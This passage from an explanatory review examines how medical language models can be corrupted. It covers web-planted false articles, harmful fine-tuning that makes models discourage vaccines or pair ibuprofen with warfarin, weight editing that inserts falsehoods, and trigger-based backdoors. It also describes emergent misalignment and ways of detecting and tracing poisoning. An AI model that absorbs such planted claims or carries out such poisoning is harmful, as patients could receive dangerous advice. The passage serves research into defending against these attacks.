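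Some of the drop in Graf's results may also come from how the models were tested. Only the untuned models got questions in the same layout as the planted text, so a tuned model could have kept the preference but shown less of it. However, Zhang and colleagues also tested in a layout that the planted text had never used, and the models still showed the beliefs.

The medical study differs from Graf's in other ways too, and the difference in measure matters a lot. Graf and colleagues compared the likelihoods of two ready-made answers, while clinicians in the medical study judged text that the models had written. Tian and Rizoiu showed, using false capitals, that a model can assign a higher likelihood to the true answer and still write the false one. Similarly, a tuned model that is nearly neutral between two brands could still produce a planted claim in a page of advice.

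The content also differed. GPT-3.5 wrote thousands of different articles for the 2025 work, all making false claims about treatment. Graf's models trained repeatedly on the same 40 passages, which may teach a model something narrower and easier to overwrite.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the medical team could have missed a partial repair. If the clean rate was 10% and each model had about 400 judged answers, as assumed earlier, halving the 4.8-point increase would have improved the result by only about one standard error.

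Medical falsehoods are more like Zhang's wrong facts than like brand preferences. A developer therefore shouldn't count on instruction tuning to remove planted claims, even though it worked well in Graf's largest models.

### Defences before training

For datasets that consist of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. The downloading program can then discard any file that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after the team contacted their maintainers.

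Harmless changes also fail the check. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The problem would be worse for medical text, because good health sites revise their pages, and a strict check would throw out every page that had corrected its advice.

Wikipedia could protect its published copies more simply by delaying them. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each copy back for a day and applied the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, the copy would contain about a fifth as much vandalism. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect roughly 89.5% of them from an edit timed to be copied before editors reverse it. Both measures work less well on articles that few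 people watch, which presumably include many on rare diseases.

Neither idea works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original version to compare with and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many separate websites. This would have kept out an invented disease that appeared only in two blog posts and two preprints. But it would also exclude new research that nobody has repeated yet, and let in popular myths such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

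One change Graf and colleagues propose for handling comments is comment-aware extraction, which would identify visitors' text when a page is converted and either remove it or filter it separately from the article. This seems the most useful of their proposals, because current filters accept or reject each page as a whole. Developers would lose some good material, since patients' accounts of side effects often appear in comments and forums.

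With provenance-aware filtering, a developer could weight text by where it came from, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post without an account. Another check compares copies of the same page from different crawls and flags visitors' text added between them. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one person can post, and removing repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments in the larger count, so stricter default settings there could protect much of the web at once.

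None of these comment checks would catch a false article that is the main text of its page, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that general filters would either. A filter for improbable strings of words can detect gibberish, and a toxicity filter can detect abuse, but a calm paragraph with a wrong drug dose contains neither. A filter would have to check the claim itself to catch it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to measure the risk in full-sized models. A developer could put harmless backdoors into a large training run at several doses, then check which ones still work after later training. A similar test for misinformation could use a harmless made-up fact, such as the capital of a fictional country. The developer would publish it on a few ordinary web pages, wait for the next crawl, and check whether the finished model repeats it with web search switched off.

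## Can a medical model be corrupted after pretraining?

A model can be corrupted after pretraining with much less false material, but the attacker needs more access. They can supply harmful examples for fine-tuning or directly change some of the model's weights (its parameters). Planting false text on the web requires no access to the model, but it works only if a developer collects the text.

Anyone can download an open model and alter the copy, but getting other people to use it is harder. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) explain how that could happen in medicine in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They expect medical developers to prefer open models that run on a hospital's own computers, because patient data is private. Research groups already download such models, fine-tune them and upload the results for others to use.

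### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

Yifan Yang and three colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025). *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version with fewer models.

The team attacked one task each in prevention, treatment and diagnosis. The prevention attack aimed to make a model advise against a COVID-19 vaccine when deciding whether a patient should have one. The treatment attack aimed to make it add both ibuprofen and warfarin, a blood thinner, to the drugs it suggested. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. The diagnosis attack aimed to make it add ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI scans to the tests it suggested, whether or not the patient needed them.

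GPT-4 wrote a normal and a harmful answer for each task, using 1,200 hospital discharge notes. The harmful vaccine answers also gave a reason, such as how the vaccine might worsen the patient's condition, which makes them harder to spot than a wrong answer without one. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of each model on normal answers to 1,000 of the notes and others on harmful answers, then tested them on the remaining 200. The table shows how often five of the eight models gave each recommendation, with the rate after normal fine-tuning listed first and the rate after harmful fine-tuning second.

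| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Harmful drug pair | CT scan | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 75.0% → 92.0% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 58.2% → 88.6% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 73.6% → 97.0% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 40.3% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 62.7% → 86.6% | 28.4% → 87.1% |

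(For the last MRI figure, the journal prints 7.06%, evidently a misprint, since the confidence interval beside it runs from 82% to 91%. The 2024 version gives 87.06%.)

These effects are much larger than the 4.8% in the pretraining experiment, and the copies trained on normal answers are a good matched control. The control matters for Llama-2 70B, which recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of patients before any fine-tuning. The poisoned copy recommended it for 2.5%, which is 5.5 points below the original model but 84 points below the matched control.

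The researchers found that poisoned models gave some advice that could have killed patients, such as recommending ibuprofen to people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave harmful advice on 200 patient summaries from published articles, so the problem was not specific to one hospital's notes. Newer models were no safer, and Llama-3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama-2 models.

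### How many harmful examples it takes

Harmful advice became more common as the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data rose. The effect kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound, but levelled off for CT scans and X-rays when about 75% of the examples were harmful. With GPT-4o, the levelling off may partly be a ceiling effect, because the normal copy already recommended a CT scan for three-quarters of patients.

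Yang's team concludes that this kind of attack needs a substantial share of harmful examples. The results in the table therefore apply best to an attacker who controls most or all of the fine-tuning data, such as someone who tunes a model and shares it as a helpful medical assistant. A dishonest employee who slipped ten bad answers into a hospital's set of 1,000 would probably achieve much less.

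Backdoors need a far smaller share of poisoned data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes counselling models that recommended a specific antidepressant after a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on counselling conversations, and both models learned the behaviour reliably when under 0.6% of the dialogue turns were poisoned. As in the earlier backdoor experiments, no normal example contradicts what follows the trigger. Two standard scores for how closely a model's text matches reference answers did not fall systematically as the poison increased. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest current systems would resist.

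### Exam scores after harmful fine-tuning

The researchers gave MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA to GPT-4o copies fine-tuned on each task. The table again shows the score after normal fine-tuning first, then the score after harmful fine-tuning.

| Task in the fine-tuning data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
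| Tests and scans | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang's team calls these scores similar, which is mostly right. Scores fell by 1.4 points on average, and the copies that recommended needless scans scored slightly higher than their controls on all three tests. But two of the six drops are over three times their standard error, which is too large for the choice of questions to explain. One is the 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA after the drug attack, which may be partly due to an unusually high-scoring control, because the three normal copies ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%. The other, a 3.7-point fall on MedMCQA after the vaccine attack, is harder to attribute to the control, since the normal copies differed by only 1.2 points on that test.

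A hospital would probably miss either drop because it would have only the poisoned model, with no matched control for comparison. It also couldn't tell from a MedQA score of 78.9% that the model advises most patients against a vaccine.

Benchmark scores also changed little in *PoisonForge* (2026), which tested models outside medicine with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned. Across 12 models and three general benchmarks, the poisoned and original models differed by 1.0 point on average and 3.4 points at most.

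### Signs in the weights and two possible defences

Yang's team looked for traces of the attack in Llama-3.3 70B. They had fine-tuned it with a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The largest values in the adapter tended to be bigger when half the training examples were harmful, and bigger still when all of them were. The team reported the same trend for Llama-2 70B in the 2024 version of the paper.

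This is hard to use as a test because someone who downloads a single model has no clean adapter to compare it with, as the researchers acknowledge. Larger values may also only mean that the examples were far from what the model would normally write. If so, a hospital that taught a model an unusual but sound local protocol could also produce larger values.

The researchers then tried shrinking the adapter's weights. They measured the attack's success rate, the share of the original model's answers that the attack changed in the intended direction. For X-rays, this fell from 100% to 72% at best, and shrinking helped less with the tasks most susceptible to attack. Even the X-ray result is a bit puzzling, because the published formula multiplies each weight *x* by 1 − αe⁻ˣ, with α at most 0.016, so a weight near zero shrinks by no more than about 1.6%. The test would be worth repeating before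 anyone relied on it.

Paraphrasing the prompts was a better defence. When GPT-4o reworded them, the success rate of the fine-tuning attack fell by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3 (the researchers probably mean percentage points). The training had used one fixed wording for each task, so the models had apparently tied some of the harmful behaviour to that wording, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. An attacker can get round this defence by training on varied wordings. After the researchers did so, paraphrasing lowered the success rate by only 10% for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama-3.3.

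When GPT-4 checked the answers, its accuracy at telling harmful ones from clean ones was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right, so the figure presumably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the harmful answers.

### Editing a single association

Direct editing changes a model's weights without any harmful training examples. Han and colleagues' method relies on a simplified picture of how a model stores facts, in which part of each of the model's many layers acts somewhat like a lookup table. When the model reads "insulin", the layer receives a list of numbers, called the key, that represents the word. It multiplies the key by a grid of weights, and the result, called the value, carries what the model associates with insulin, such as treating high blood sugar. An attacker works out which value would make the model complete a sentence about insulin falsely, then adjusts the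 grid so that the same key produces that value.

This adjustment also affects other keys, by an amount that depends on how much they resemble the edited one. In simplified form:

change in another key's value = s × (false value − old value)

Here *s* measures the overlap between the two keys. A reworded sentence about insulin produces nearly the same key, so *s* is close to 1 and the false association carries over. For a sentence about broken bones, the key is very different, so *s* is close to 0 and almost nothing changes. An edit can therefore persist when a sentence is reworded, yet leave most of the model's other knowledge unchanged.

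In the preprint *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) tested 1,038 false biomedical statements this way. The journal version has a new set of 1,025. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that EleutherAI trained on The Pile. Each edit changed one grid, which holds about 67 million numbers, or 1.1% of the weights. The 99.7% below is an average over separate attacks, so it doesn't mean that one model held a thousand falsehoods at once.

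| Test on GPT-J | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates the false completion as more likely than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, with the sentence reworded | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Written answer to a related prompt moves closer to the false statement | – | 79.8% |
| Perplexity on other text | 7.82 | 7.82 |

The 79.8% is how often a program judged the model's answer after the edit to be closer in meaning to the false statement than its answer before the edit. The prompts asked about other aspects of the edited fact, such as how the drug works. If the edit had no effect and the wording varied at random, the later answer would be closer about half the time, so the edit clearly spread to related questions. However, the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the answers repeated the falsehood.

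The written examples show this spread more clearly. The researchers edited GPT-J to state that mosquito bites cause Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a bacterial infection that ticks carry. When asked about treatment, the model recommended ways to avoid mosquito bites. After another edit, it said insulin is mainly used to prevent *low* blood sugar, an error that could kill a patient who acted on it. Other answers were muddled, such as an explanation of how insulin works that drifted into a confused description of a different hormone, glucagon.

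### Was the rest of the model intact?

The preprint's claim that other performance stayed intact rests on perplexity, which was unchanged to two decimal places. This shows that the edited model could still predict ordinary text. But perplexity is averaged over a large body of text, so it would hardly change if the model got a few drug facts wrong. The journal version adds a check with prompts unrelated to the edit, and the edited models' answers changed less than those of models fine-tuned on the same false statement.

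Han and colleagues also showed that an exam can detect edits to a model. They wrote 1,048 false statements, each about the subject of a US medical licensing question, and used them to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. This doesn't mean its score fell by 36 points, because some of the original answers must have been wrong already. But it suggests that exam scores stay flat after an ordinary edit because so few questions ask about the edited fact.

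The journal study covered four models with no more than ten billion parameters each, including Meditron-7B, a medical version of Llama-2. The researchers warn that larger models may behave differently. They also argue that an edited base model would pass its false facts on to chatbots that other developers build from it. This is plausible, but they mainly tested the edited models themselves, and later fine-tuning could weaken an edit.

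Editing can also have wider effects than the attacker intended. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) reports that edits inserted misinformation into general-purpose models with little effect on their general knowledge and reasoning, but that inserting a single biased sentence made their output more biased overall.

### A small test on breast cancer questions

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already tried to corrupt a clinical model by both fine-tuning and editing it. They used BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical literature, and a copy they had trained further on 65,000 anonymised notes from breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. With help from a cancer specialist, they wrote 44 questions about treatment and side effects and chose wrong terms to insert into the answers.

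One of these was mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, a model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning recommended mesna instead of loperamide and made up a mechanism to justify it. When asked about nausea, an edited model suggested mesna as an alternative to a genuine anti-nausea drug. The wrong terms appeared much more often in the fine-tuned models' answers than in the clean models' answers.

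Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures can hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones, but their figures only partly support this. On ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a correct answer, the clean BioGPT models scored 0.85 and 1.00, the fine-tuned ones 0.69 and 0.73, and the edited ones 0.25 and 0.31. A well-aimed test should find such a gap, and these questions covered the very subjects that the team had attacked. Fluency was a poor guide, since the fine-tuned models' answers had lower perplexity than the clean models' answers, meaning that they were rated as more natural.

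This was a small study on an old design, and none of its scores measure clinical harm. It is still useful as an early comparison of the access each method needs. Das and colleagues assume that someone who poisons training data never sees the weights, while someone who edits a model needs them. They also describe PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to spread misinformation and put the edited model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

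### When bad medical advice spreads beyond medicine

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 synthetic user questions in each of several fields, including health. Each set of wrong answers made the model behave badly outside the field it covered, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), harmless versions of the same data don't have a comparable effect, so the extra training alone isn't the cause.

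This spread is bad for users but could help a tester, who might catch a crudely poisoned medical model by asking it about something else. An attacker may be able to prevent the spread by adding ordinary data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible misbehaviour outside medicine after Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were fine-tuned on equal parts bad medical advice and normal chat. Stopping training early is less reliable. In most cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of what the model had learned about the task, but with medical data the wider misbehaviour appeared early, along with the bad advice itself.

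Yang's team tested its models' other abilities only on medical exams, so it is unclear whether a model that had learned to discourage vaccination would also have given bad advice on subjects outside medicine, such as money.

### The routes compared by access

The table also includes a route that leaves the model unchanged. Many medical chatbots are apps built on another company's commercial model, and the company that makes the app can add instructions that users never see. In the 2025 fine-tuning study, harmful hidden instructions cut GPT-4o's rate of recommending vaccines from 88.1% to 6.5%.

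| Route | Access the attacker needs | False material used in tests | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted on the web | A way to post where crawlers collect pages | 2,000 articles in the vaccine run | Users of any model trained on those pages |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Control of the examples, or a copy of the model to tune and share | Up to 1,000 answers per task | Users of the tuned model |
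| Direct editing | A copy of the weights and a way to pass it on | One false statement per edit | Users of the altered copy |
| Hidden instructions | Control of the app | A few sentences | Users of the app |

When several hospitals fine-tune a model together, attackers have another way to corrupt it, even if every hospital is honest. In federated training, each hospital tunes the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how whoever runs the server could add a backdoor to a medical question-answering model without access to any hospital's data. They could use invented conversations in which a trigger phrase leads to an otherwise normal answer that recommends a particular clinic.

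Planted text, harmful fine-tuning and editing can all cause narrow harm while exam scores stay roughly normal. None of them requires much money. The vaccine articles cost $5, Han and colleagues put the cost of generating the false statements and test prompts for their preprint at $9.96, and Yang's team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter PMC-LLaMA on a single graphics processor. The main obstacle to planting text on the web is getting enough pages into the corpus. Someone with an altered copy of a model must instead persuade other people to trust it.

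The web route has the widest potential reach, since one set of false pages could affect every developer who uses the same crawl. When a customer fine-tunes a commercial model through the company's own service, only that customer's version is affected. An altered open model falls in between, and its reach depends on how many people download it or build new models from it.

Damage done after pretraining is also easier to trace and undo. If a false claim came from pretraining, a developer would have to search billions of pages for its source and might have to retrain the model. With fine-tuning, a developer who kept the 1,000 examples can read them all, delete the bad ones and tune the original model again. But someone who downloads a finished model may never see its training examples, so Yang's team advises using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources.

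To detect edited weights, Han and colleagues suggest comparing a hash of the downloaded file with one from the original developer. Any change to the weights would change the hash, including legitimate fine-tuning, so they also propose keeping a permanent record of every update and having clinicians approve each new version before its release. They have not tested these measures on a large scale. A matching hash would assure a hospital that nobody had altered the model since the developer released it, but it could not reveal false claims the model had learned before then.

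## Do models that nobody poisoned also repeat false medical claims?

Models often repeat false medical claims even when there is no sign that anyone poisoned them, and some do it far more than others. The 4.8% increase in harmful answers in the vaccine experiment was relative to a clean model that already gave some. A hospital that finds its model giving bad advice therefore needs to know how much bad advice an ordinary model would give.

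### False claims in hospital notes and Reddit posts

In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test, *Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted by two physicians; 140 health myths that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on public forums; and 300 short patient cases that physicians wrote and checked.

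Reports differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, and Becker's Hospital Review repeats those numbers. A comment from *The Lancet*, reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. The larger figures are almost certainly right, since the comment comes from the journal's publisher.

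The neutral prompt asked a model to check the text for incorrect medical information. Ten other versions added a bad argument, such as that everyone believes the claim. Failing to reject a false claim counted as "accepting" it. The table combines figures from Science-Based Medicine and a more detailed summary of the study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

| Material and prompt | False claims accepted |
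|---|---|
| All material, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral prompt | 46% |
| Reddit posts, neutral prompt | 9% |
| All material, a senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All material, ignoring the advice will lead to disaster | 34% |
| All material, everyone believes the claim | About 12% |

The gap between 46% and 9% is the study's most quoted result. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* attributes it to writing style, reporting that models were much worse at rejecting the "exact same claim" in clinical language. However, Mount Sinai describes the notes and the Reddit posts as containing different claims. The Reddit claims were common myths, which many web pages rebut, while physicians made up the recommendations in the notes. One told patients to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, which sounds much more reasonable than the garlic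 claim. Style may well matter, but to measure its effect, researchers would have to write every claim in both styles.

The overall 32% depends on the share of prompts that came from each type of material. If models also accepted about 9% of the false claims in the patient cases, discharge notes must have made up about 62% of the neutral prompts. With a smaller share of notes, the same models would have had a lower overall figure.

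The three-point rise with a senior clinician's endorsement is also hard to interpret. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything *incorrect*, while the clinician version asks whether the model considers it *correct*. A model with a slight tendency to answer yes would reject more claims in the first case and accept more in the second, whatever it made of the clinician. (Live Science lists this endorsement among the tricks that made models more sceptical, but the more detailed reports have it raising acceptance.)

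GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged over 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. The medically fine-tuned models did worse than the general ones. Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates are a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026.

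A low acceptance rate doesn't prove good medical judgement either. One model seemed very resistant only because it refused to answer in the required format. Others may reject too many claims. A model that flagged every recommendation as wrong would accept no false claims, but it would be useless to a doctor. When the researchers asked models whether neutral prompts contained a logical fallacy, false alarms reached 62%.

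None of these percentages can be used directly as the clean rate missing from the 2025 poisoning experiment. Omar's team showed a model a false claim and asked it to judge the claim, whereas clinicians in the poisoning study judged what models wrote. The physicians' inserted claims also varied in potential harm. Drinking cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus could delay urgent treatment, but skipping an orange before a blood test would rarely hurt anyone.

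A better baseline would come from ordinary questions that don't supply the falsehood. Jia and colleagues found that 10% of answers to neutral questions supported a disputed claim, though they tested only twelve claims. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an audit in which researchers put 50 everyday-style questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots in February 2025. The range of topics is good, but 50 questions per chatbot are too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the vaccine run. If a chatbot's true error rate were 10%, chance alone could easily move its score by 8 percentage points in either direction.

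### Clinical trials of heroin and toasters

Omar's study doesn't show what the models would have answered without the false text. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) by asking the same questions with and without false evidence. They started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each asking whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The evidence was the randomised trials the reviewers had used.

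In both the question and the trial reports, the researchers then replaced the treatment with nonsense words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects such as bowling balls, or dangerous substances such as heroin and mustard gas. GPT-5-mini made the replacements but refused in three of the dangerous cases, which left 809 altered questions. Nine models answered them, with "uncertain" as a fourth option.

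Without the trial reports in the prompt, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they gave much the same answers for heroin as for the real drug. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, each of the nine models chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often, on average, for altered treatments than for real ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

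The models' written reasoning rarely included an objection. For dangerous substances presented with evidence, up to 80% of the reasoning contained no sign that anything was odd. Sometimes the reasoning included a problem but explained it away, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B, the team tracked how the prompt changed the model's internal numbers for the word "toaster". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers for everyday objects from those for real treatments. After about six mentions in the altered trial reports, the classifier labeled "toaster" a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials didn't have this effect, so a medical context alone wasn't enough. This is only one word in one model, but it suggests how a prompt can temporarily override what a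 model learned in training.

The questions began by asking what the given studies show, so if the reports state that patients on heroin had lower blood pressure, "lower" is the correct reading. It is therefore reasonable to object to calling these answers failures, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should normally stick to the documents they receive. But the models could also have added that the reports looked false or the treatment was dangerous. In the free-form version of the test, where nothing prevented such a warning, they usually gave confident answers without one.

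The team tried two fixes on two small models. In the first fix, a separate model flagged suspicious evidence. In the second, the model answered from what it had learned in training, then received that answer along with the false reports. Both fixes made the models somewhat better at detecting the problem, but the models still tended to follow the false reports.

Images can mislead models in a similar way. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a crude fake prescription with placeholder names swayed some models that answer questions about medical scans. A user without any medical credentials could also reverse their answers within three turns by pushing back.

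These experiments are still relevant to chatbots with web search, which add the pages they find to their own prompts. Someone who publishes a false trial report online might influence a chatbot's answers even if the report never enters a training corpus. Mo and colleagues expect their results to extend to such chatbots, although they supplied the evidence themselves and did not test live search. The chatbot would stop giving the false answer once the page was no longer in its prompt, whereas poisoning changes the model itself.

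### Errors with no false text behind them

Models also make up medical falsehoods that appear neither in the prompt nor, as far as anyone can tell, in the training text. Researchers usually call these hallucinations. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more broadly to include any misleading medical content a model generates, whatever its cause. A claim learned from a saboteur's article would therefore count too.

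Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. This is surprising because developers train medical models on extra medical text partly to make them more reliable.

In three of the seven tasks, a model had to judge a suggested answer, notice that none of the options was right, or recognise that a question was nonsense. In the other four, it had to match research papers with their PubMed numbers or links. Like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example, PubMed numbers follow no pattern a model could learn, so we should expect wrong answers even from a model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus. For this reason, and because the tasks were not typical patient questions, the 51.3% doesn't mean that medical models mislead patients half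 the time.

The gap between the two groups isn't good evidence that medical training causes hallucinations, because the models differed in much more than medical training. In the first version of the paper, the medical models included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, both adapted from Meta's early LLaMA models. The general ones included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0, which were newer and far more capable. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) argues that general ability doesn't explain the gap, citing similar accuracies of 88.7% for medical models and 85.2% for general ones. Those figures would support the argument if they came from the same models on a broad test, but it's hard to believe that MedAlpaca-13B could match o1-preview.

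A fairer comparison would use a medical model and the general model it came from. Mo and colleagues tested a pair close to this: the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and the general model Qwen2.5-7B. The medical model was no better at resisting false evidence. But it had also been trained in step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the medical text.

Some hallucinations contradict correct information that the model has been given. Kim and colleagues had seven annotators with medical training check models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. In one example, a model reported an irregular pulse that wasn't among the patient's emergency department findings. This error can be explained without a false article about pulses in the training corpus, so searching for one would waste time.

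Invented references are another clear example. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in papers from PubMed Central. A typical one combined a plausible but nonexistent title with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A model can assemble such a reference from pieces of its training data, even if that data contains no false references.

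The Pile already included PubMed Central articles, and developers will presumably include newer ones in future corpora. If they do, a later model could learn a fabricated reference from one of them as ordinary training text. Its error would then come from the corpus, even though nobody had planted it there.

### Did chatbots learn about bixonimania?

Bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented, is the best-documented case of chatbots repeating a fake disease after it appeared online. The preprints describing it named a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". According to Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström reasoned that a university and a named researcher would make the condition look credible to both software and people.

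The published chatbot answers about bixonimania don't all have the same explanation. According to Smithsonian magazine, some were replies to users who asked about it by name. Those answers are very weak evidence that a model learned the name in training, because a chatbot may describe any disease that a user mentions. In an earlier experiment by Omar's group, described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, chatbots confidently explained conditions that the researchers had made up for the test, so the models could hardly have learned about them in training.

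Other answers were to questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. If those users never mentioned the name, the chatbot must have got it from web search, earlier messages or training, because the word is too odd to guess.

Web search most likely explains the early cases, because the answers appeared so soon after the posts. Developers normally finish pretraining a model months before the public can use it. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the chatbots that repeated the claim, was also part of the Bing search engine. Osmanovic Thunström notes that chatbots now draw on live information from the internet. The case confirms that a fake disease described in a preprint can end up in a chatbot's answer, but it isn't evidence of poisoned training data.

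Training may have played a larger part later. A peer-reviewed article cited the preprints and called bixonimania an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström thinks made it look more real to the models. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) suggests that the researchers who spread the error had relied on AI output. That may be true, but people also copy references from other papers without reading them, so the citations alone don't prove it.

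### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A single wrong answer is weak evidence of poisoning. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and a poisoned one to 14.8%, as in the earlier example. The poisoned model is 1.48 times as likely to give a harmful answer. A tester who put the chance of poisoning at 1% before seeing a harmful answer should raise it to about 1.5%.

Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't help much unless the tester also knows how often an unpoisoned model accepts false medical claims. Omar and colleagues found acceptance rates from about 10% to over 60% across models, so a rate a few points higher than another model's could easily come from a difference in size or training.

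A tester can learn more by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the false claim remains.

| Possible source of the false claim | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question or document | Ask a neutral question in a new conversation, without the document | The claim disappears |
| Web search | Switch search off | The claim disappears |
| Training text | Ask in many wordings, with no documents or search | The same claim keeps coming back |
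| A guess by the model | Ask in many wordings, with no documents or search | The details keep changing |

The last two rows are suggestive but not conclusive, because a model that is guessing can give the same wrong answer every time if that answer happens to seem most likely. A model may also give a false answer because it tends to go along with the user. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models wrote medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the request made no sense. The tester should therefore ask separately, in neutral words, whether the claim is true.

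If the claim survives these tests, the next step is to search the training corpus for it. Jia and colleagues could do this because some developers publish their corpora. Outsiders can't search the corpora of most commercial models, and the *Lancet* comment lists undisclosed training data as one reason the risk is hard to judge.

A match in the corpus is better evidence of where a model learned a false claim if it includes something distinctive. Plenty of pages might recommend cold milk for an upset stomach, and a model could on its own extend that advice to a bleeding oesophagus. But if a model with search switched off answered a description of sore, pink eyelids with "bixonimania", it would almost certainly have learned the word from text about the hoax. An unusual wrong dose or a made-up trial name could also help identify the source. Dates help too, because a model whose training data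 ended before the false page appeared shouldn't produce the claim, while a later version might.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected pages and see whether the error goes away. Replacing those pages with accurate text on the same subject would make the retrained model a matched control. This is feasible for a small research model but very expensive for a commercial one. A developer could instead continue training two copies of a smaller model, one on the suspected pages and one on corrected versions. That would show that the pages can teach the error, but not that they taught it to the commercial model.

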